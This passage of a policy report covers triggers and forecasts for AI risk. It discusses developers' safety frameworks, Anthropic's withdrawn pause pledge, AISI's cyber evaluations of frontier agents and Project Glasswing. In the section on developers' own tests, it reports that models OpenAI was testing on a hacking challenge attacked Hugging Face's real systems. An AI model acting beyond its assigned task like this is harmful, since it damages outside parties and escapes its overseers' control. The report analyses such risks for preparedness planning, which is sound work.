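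Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared households that received the money with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less costly debt. The payments were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the households may explain part of the result. The comparison is also stronger evidence about giving cash early instead of not at all than about giving it early instead of a month later.

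A false alarm would have done little harm here, since poor households can use $53 even if the river stays low. The agencies could also check many years of river levels to see how often their thresholds would have been met. The water company can copy the agreement on money and duties, but it has no similar record for checking its own thresholds.

### Capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

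The best-known triggers in AI are in the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them, as they stood that December. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protection. Nine set conditions for stopping a model's release, and eight for stopping its development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that effort, a model could get a low score even though it is above the threshold.

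OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model is at the High level if it significantly amplifies existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is at the Critical level if it presents a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

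Other thresholds are much vaguer. The technology company G42 promises strict measures "when an AI's capabilities could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which arguably describes many models already in use. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily, but benchmark questions can leak into training data and models can reach the maximum score. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement while the science is still new.

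*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' safety frameworks against the assurance people expect from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every point would still score only a little over half. The scores measure written commitments, so they may not reflect how well a company would respond in practice.

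Developers usually test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, so a test result sets off the response. Early-warning tests are quicker, cheaper checks of whether a model is getting close. A developer might run them each time it has doubled the computing power used for training, and carry out a full assessment if the results are worrying. These tests give earlier notice, but they still require a model to test. AIGI (2025), the AI governance initiative at Oxford, recommends assigning a model to a risk tier before pre-training, based on estimates of what it will be able to do. Each tier would have its own protective measures, so developers could use a forecast to start preparing them before the model existed.

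### The EU's duty to forecast

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to make forecasts. The Code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

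The estimated date does not by itself require a developer to act, but Measure 4.2 comes close to making a forecast the trigger. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. It can restrict or withhold the model and add safeguards, and must then reassess the risks. The Code does not define "soon", so a developer whose estimated date is two years away could argue that it does not need to act yet.

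The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer whose earlier tests had missed dangerous abilities would therefore need a wider margin. The duty to protect a model against theft does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable one.

Developers must give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, within five business days of confirming the frameworks. The office should therefore receive the estimated dates, but its staff also have to use them. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting complained that following the frontier of AI was "nobody's job" at the office, and they asked for a foresight unit. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic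 risks and copyright transparency*, the office has since discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could support their risk assessments.

The same experts also criticised a trigger in the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Only a handful of models qualified when the Act passed, but the experts cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. Because the amount of computing used in training grows every year, a fixed threshold needs a set date for revising it.

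### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how this commitment changed when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that slowing down alone would only make it fall behind. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a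 significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic made this change in response to what it saw its competitors and governments doing, not because of a forecast of capabilities or a test result.

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", but defends the change, arguing in part that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all AI companies' safety promises worthless.

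Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July. One gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. That makes Anthropic's judgements easier to check, but it doesn't restore the pledge. A planner should avoid depending on a trigger that somebody else can cancel. If the water company had counted on a pause to give it more time, it would have lost that time without any change in what AI could do.

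### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cyber security. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The pause fits the framework, which requires safeguards for Critical models during development.

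OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level on 1 September. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and, two days later, began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

Both times, OpenAI was responding to what it had observed in a model it already had, though the evidence was weaker in August. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was over the threshold, but it could not rule it out, and it treated that as enough reason to take measures it could later reverse. It made the formal designation 25 days later. The flood agencies had followed the same order, preparing on the first signal and making payments on the second. Unlike them, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged the results and chose the response itself.

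Those 25 days helped OpenAI far more than they could help the water company. If open-weight models follow Astra's release by 4 to 7 months, gangs will have a similar model between January and April 2027. A company that already had its approvals and started building on 7 August would finish a year later, 4 to 7 months after gangs got the model. The gap would be longer if gangs can do enough damage with a weaker model.

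### Automatic trip wires or regular review

Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should let a threshold set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means when a system crosses one. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues would rather use indicators as a basis for regular assessment.

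They do recommend triggers for reassessment. Planners who assume that powerful AI is far off should reconsider if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Such a trigger starts a review, and the reviewers decide what to do.

Painter (2025), METR's policy director, makes the case for firmer commitments in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He finds that arguments about AI policy often stem from different intuitions about how fast AI will improve. An if-then commitment avoids that argument, because people can agree on what to do if a model passes a certain test without agreeing on when it will. If the sceptics are right, the model never passes and the company never has to intervene. Painter has also seen such commitments lead companies to hire more people for security and safety,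 because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay their next model.

Sceptics still bear some of the burden, since somebody has to fund the tests and have the safeguards ready. That burden can be large for small developers. One told Painter that meeting the security requirements might take all 30 of its staff off research.

Painter's other worry is that testers are running out of tasks that models fail. METR spent months writing research tasks that would take a person a full working day, and early agents already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. A developer that relies on failed tests to show that its model is below a threshold will find that harder to show with every generation. Testers will then often be unable to rule out that a model has reached the threshold, and a trigger based on that finding will fire often. Painter suggests that some triggers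 may have to use other evidence, such as how people use the models or what incidents they report.

He also describes an escape clause in METR's original proposal for these frameworks. It would let a developer continue if it believed that other companies' models had already made the risk intolerable and that stopping would only make matters worse. The developer would then have to notify the authorities, argue for state intervention and be open with its employees and the public about the danger. Anthropic's argument in 2026 resembles the clause's grounds for continuing. If a developer publishes the whole clause in advance, outsiders can judge whether it is keeping its word when it continues.

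Whether a trigger should be automatic depends mostly on how easily people can undo the response. The water company can reconnect its pumps within days of a false alarm, so it loses little by acting automatically. A government can't repeal a licensing law that quickly, so it should look at the evidence first. To guard against endless delay, the trigger could start a 60-day review, and the measure would go ahead unless the reviewers cancelled it by the deadline and published their reasons.

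### Five scenarios for 2030

Triggers chosen for the most likely future may be useless if a different one occurs. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) gives British departments five contrasting futures for testing their policies. The futures combine six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

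For an earlier set of scenarios, the office defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, and experts voted to choose the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition updates that set. The office doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and it leaves out any new action by the UK government so that departments can add their own.

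For each scenario, a department asks whether its policy would still achieve its aim and what it would have to change. Suppose an employment department plans to pay for a year of retraining for office workers who lose their jobs. The first three columns below summarise the scenarios, and the last illustrates what the department might conclude.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Work and the economy | Result for the retraining plan |
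|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | losses in certain sectors and roles, minimal growth from AI | a small programme is enough if it reaches those sectors |
| Open Frontier | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | considerable losses, modest growth | needs many more places, with little extra tax revenue |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | many new roles, an economic boom | works well, because there are jobs to train for |
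| Transformation Economy | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | widespread losses, profits mostly go abroad | too few jobs for those who retrain, and less profit to tax |
| Take-Off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | widespread losses, substantial growth | training for other office work is mostly wasted |

The plan fails in two of the five futures. Nobody has claimed that the five are equally likely, so this doesn't mean the plan has a two-in-five chance of failing. But the department now knows that the plan depends on there being jobs to retrain for, and it can base a trigger on that. If, for two quarters in a row, fewer than 40% of participants find work within six months of finishing, the department could move money from retraining to income support.

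This trigger works even if the department never finds out which scenario it is in. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another, so a trigger that depended on "Transformation Economy" arriving might never be met.

### Job losses as a trigger

If a government waits for actual job losses before it spends money on displaced workers, its choice of indicator determines how early it acts.

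*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the August update of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's Stanford "Canaries" research, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, a year earlier, had put the relative decline at 13%. The update did not find large job losses across the economy. A government that waited for general unemployment to rise would have seen little reason to act, but it would have had a warning if it had also watched employment among young people in exposed jobs.

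The gap alone doesn't show how much of the decline is due to AI. Higher interest rates may have reduced hiring in the same occupations, and the gap can also widen because the comparison group is doing well. A department could reduce the risk of a false alarm by checking whether the gap is wider at firms that use AI heavily.

The department might then base the trigger on the gap that the national statistics office reports every quarter. If the gap exceeds 15% for two quarters in a row and is wider at firms that use AI heavily, the minister has three months to open extra training places and extend unemployment benefits. The department might mainly be concerned about a gap of 20%, but it sets the threshold lower to allow for delays in the data. The extra help ends if the gap stays below 10% for a year.

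The minister can meet that deadline only if the government has already done the years of preparation that Sarma and colleagues warn about. The two Stanford estimates may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the gap grew by about 6 percentage points in a year. At that pace, a government that began a three-year programme of legislation when the gap was 19% would make its first payments when it had reached 37%. If the system were already in place, the government could pay within three months, when the gap was between 20% and 21%.

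## Cyber security in 2025 and 2026: the procedure tested

Cyber security is a real test of the water company's procedure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated how fast agents were improving at cyber security. New models soon exceeded that estimate, and companies and governments had to respond before the capability spread.

### AISI's trend before April 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. AISI's May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives both figures. The February estimate was internal at the time, so outside planners did not have it before the next models arrived.

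The tasks are separate exercises in skills such as attacking websites and figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The February doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction or a fixed law.

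A planner still needs a date. Suppose the water company had chosen an 80% horizon of eight hours as its threshold for concern. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Counting from September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the company would have expected the capability in December 2028 or August 2027. Other models were already better at hacking than Sonnet 4.5, so both dates are somewhat too late. If the best model's horizon was twice as long, both dates move one doubling earlier, to April 2028 and April 2027.

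### What arrived in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

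AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had never finished it because it got stuck in the office part of the network. Of AISI's simulations, Cooling Tower is the closest to an attack on the water company's pumps. A plan to test only after each major release would have missed this improvement, because Anthropic had already announced the model.

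OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. If one developer withheld a model, it would therefore not delay the capability for long.

The separate exercises include six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI concluded that both models had substantially exceeded both of its trends, but that it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

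If those six exercises are representative, agents passed the eight-hour mark by May 2026. In that case, the November trend was about 31 months too late and the February trend about 15. Six exercises are weak evidence for an exact horizon, especially as AISI has few human timings for them. Still, the errors are so large that even the rule of thumb of halving the expected wait would have given dates after May 2026: mid-2027 when applied in November 2025, and November 2026 when applied in February 2026. A planner should therefore treat half the wait as an early date but not as the earliest possible one.

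These results don't show that agents could break into a well-defended company. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. That description fits a water company where nobody monitors the network at night better than it fits a bank.

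### A hardened network, solved at the first try

In April, AISI expected that simulations without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, called Zero Energy, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The simulated network belongs to a fictional research company and has strong access controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. AISI did not plant an attack route for the models to find.

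AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be a large change from April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

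Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several things that made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching. One of Windows' built-in defences was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do once it has some access than of whether it can get in.

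AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain a challenge for much longer. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI said that progress in 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

A five-month construction time makes such tests difficult to use as triggers. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, agents' horizons roughly double during construction. To stay unsolved for a year after that, the test would need tasks about 12 times as long as those that agents can manage when design begins. At the pace of early 2026, agents would have solved even tasks of that length before the year was over.

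### A restricted release to defenders

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Toner recommended using the adaptation buffer in a similar way.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Some partners also used the model for other defensive work, including at one bank, where it helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

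In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered industries with little representation in the first, including power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single town's water company would affect far fewer, but the company can still benefit if its suppliers are partners and it installs their updates.

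In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the programme "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. AISI's independent tests support the claim that Mythos Preview led in April at carrying out attacks, but finding flaws in code is a different skill, and most of the published comparisons of that skill come from Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic's reason for withholding details is the software industry's custom of keeping a new flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a repair is available, so that users can update first.

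### More flaws found than repaired

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91% were real and that 62% were in fact high or critical.

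People then have to report each flaw, design a repair and test it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, although that figure presumably excludes flaws not yet repaired.

The table below counts flaws at all levels of severity and shows how little the repairs had caught up by the end of the summer. The first row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The others come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found that Anthropic's public list of flaws did not match its summary dashboard.

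| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| about five months after launch, by the list | about 2,550 | 202 | 8% |
| about five months after launch, by the dashboard | about 2,550 | 421 | 17% |

In May, Anthropic expected many more repairs soon because most of the 90-day period remained. By the time of Garrity's analysis, that period was over or nearly over for the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 421 repairs on the dashboard were for flaws in that group, maintainers had repaired only about a quarter of the group. Anthropic probably misses some unannounced repairs, so the true share may be higher.

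According to the dashboard, maintainers were fixing roughly 100 flaws a month over the summer. At that pace, they would need about 19 months to fix the reported flaws that were still open, even if no new reports arrived. Based on the list's figures, they would need more than five years. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings in total, and about 90% of them had not yet reached a maintainer.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings are real, because the list contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than repaired ones (202). But the 247 make up about 10% of everything reported, as one would expect if Anthropic's rate is right, and the roughly 2,100 findings that are still undecided could change the picture either way. Garrity's point about severity is better supported. Where both ratings exist, the model rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and the maintainers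 only 51.3%. Accurate ratings matter a great deal when people can repair only a fraction of the flaws and use the ratings to decide which to repair first.

Companies repaired flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, users of a separate Anthropic product, which runs on a less capable model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws. They had staff for the work, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. The bottleneck is therefore mostly a shortage of people in particular places, such as open-source projects that rely on volunteers, and money can relieve some of it. Anthropic has begun to support a foundation that helps open-source maintainers process reports.

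Repairs also create work for the customers who install them. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many repairs as usual. The water company has to test and install such updates, and it may have to wait for the next maintenance stop to update the machines that run the pumps. Until then, attackers can still use the flaw on those machines, however quickly the supplier released the repair.

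### Who should get early access

Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. If that was right, a general release would have let attackers misuse the model at once, while most defenders were still learning to use it. But Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200 by June.

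The safeguards on American models can hinder defenders outside such a programme, as they did when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to reconstruct how intruders had moved through its systems in a July attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites the case against proposals to ban Chinese models from the United States, arguing that a ban would have left an important American company unable to defend its own networks.

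This is only one case, and Hugging Face has far more skill with open models than most companies, but the case suggests a preparation that takes little effort. Before an attack, a defender can apply to a programme that lifts safeguards for verified security staff, or install an open-weight model and practise with it. Doing either during an attack would delay the response. The UK government describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab* how it is already trying out frontier models in its own defence.

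The repair figures also suggest that early access should go first to organisations that can act on what they find, because that is where it does the most good. A supplier that can repair its own code removes flaws for everyone who uses it, while another group that only finds flaws adds to the maintainers' backlog. Anthropic's June expansion, which included many suppliers, partly follows this logic.

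### Harm during developers' own tests

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI, before releasing its models, had asked them to solve a hacking challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model then attacked Hugging Face's real systems. Axios adds that models have sometimes done such things before their developers knew.

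The attack on Hugging Face came from inside a developer and involved a model that nobody outside had, so the danger came before the model's release. A plan that counted on 4 to 7 months before the capability spread did not cover this harm. A more accurate estimate of the open-weight delay would not have helped, because the error was in the list of possible attackers.

The developer is best placed to prevent this kind of harm, by cutting test systems off from the internet and monitoring the agents. These protections must be in place before the model is first tested, which is earlier than any date in a public forecast. An outside company can do little about a developer's tests, but the measures that would help it against a gang would also help here, such as detecting intruders quickly and being able to isolate affected machines. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the real attack and later failed every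 attempt at Zero Energy, so planners should not treat failure on a hardened network as proof that a model is harmless.

### The lead time obtained

The company's main worry is still a gang with an open-weight model. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported a senior AISI official's estimate that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. By that estimate, an open model could match Mythos Preview between September and November.

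Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones, came sooner, but it averaged 17 steps, closer to Opus 4.6's average than to Mythos Preview's. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it has since done so. UK AISI / CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports similar results from other tests in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It made progress on the hardest tests, which involve finding new flaws in real software, but solved none of them. Irregular attributes the remaining gap less to a lack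 of knowledge than to difficulty keeping a long operation on course after setbacks.

Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Maintainers take about that long to repair one serious flaw. Counting back from the model's release by the delay that Barry measured puts it roughly level with the best models of early 2026, just before Mythos Preview.

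By early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test in which an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at hacking. But Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro may already do so, since it trails the general frontier by only about three months. The last column below is therefore the lead time only up to the latest date for which there is evidence.

| Counting from | To Kimi K3, which completed the attack once in ten attempts | To early December 2026, with no proven match for Mythos Preview |
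|---|---|---|
| Cybench forecast, February 2025 | 17 to 18 months | 21 to 22 months |
| AISI's 8-month estimate, November 2025 | 8 to 9 months | 12 to 13 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | under 4 months | nearly 8 months |

A gang that can try ten companies needs only the weaker model, so the shorter times apply. Only the first of the two forecasts gave enough notice for the company's 18-month project, and only if gangs had to wait for a model that matched Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3 was good enough for them, the project would have finished too late, in August 2026, just after Moonshot published that model.

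The company's quick trigger, which allowed two weeks for disconnecting remote access, would have worked fairly well. UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. The company would have disconnected remote access by 6 August if the first version reported Kimi K3's complete attack, or by 26 August if only the update did, at most about a month after gangs could download the model.

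Some attackers are already using AI. In July the security company Sysdig claimed to have documented the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, according to Fortune. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" can mean very little, and neither report shows that the attackers had anything like Mythos Preview. But the reports do show that the lead time to the first harm can be shorter than the lead time to a match for the best model.

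### What a better forecast would have changed

The errors in AISI's two trends look enormous if the company simply uses each trend to calculate the latest date it can start preparing. The table assumes a delay of 4 to 7 months and a preparation time of 18 months.

| Basis for the date | Eight-hour cyber tasks | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| doubling every 8 months | December 2028 | October 2027 to January 2028 |
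| doubling every 4.7 months | August 2027 | June to September 2026 |
| what happened | by May 2026 | March to June 2025 |

In practice, the company would have started when it heard about Mythos Preview in April 2026, whichever trend it had believed, and finished in October 2027. With a perfect forecast in November 2025, it could have started at once and finished in May 2027, which would still have been late. The forecast error therefore delayed it by about five months, far less than the 31 months by which the trend was wrong, because the company would have corrected its plan when it heard about Mythos Preview.

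If the company had instead completed its six months of approvals and contracts in advance, as the staged plan recommends, it could have started building in April 2026 and finished a year later. This would have saved the company six months, slightly more than a perfect forecast would have.

Much of the preparation needed did not depend on the forecast. On 1 December the NCSC published its warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and practising the response to an attack. Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new and that only the urgency had changed.

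These measures also stop ordinary attackers. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, which traces 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes: flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and flaws in remote services. A water company that closed its unnecessary remote connections in 2025 would have benefited whether the doubling time was 8 months or 4.7 months, and even if AI had made no progress.

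Two items on the NCSC's list are harder to carry out. The agency wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, and to take old systems offline if they cannot update or monitor them. For the water company, the second means something like the separate network, which takes a year to build. The company could not have treated that as a no-regret measure, so the forecast mattered here. The annual report also forecasts repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. A state can steal a closed model or build its own, so a company that fears an attack by a state should not count on the open-weight delay.

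Receiving Mythos Preview's reports six months sooner would, by itself, have helped open-source maintainers little. At last summer's pace, they would have repaired about 600 more flaws, compared with more than 26,000 findings. Earlier warning would have helped only if somebody had used the time to pay and train more people to check reports and write fixes. Nobody needed an accurate forecast to do that, because maintainers were short of time before the model existed.
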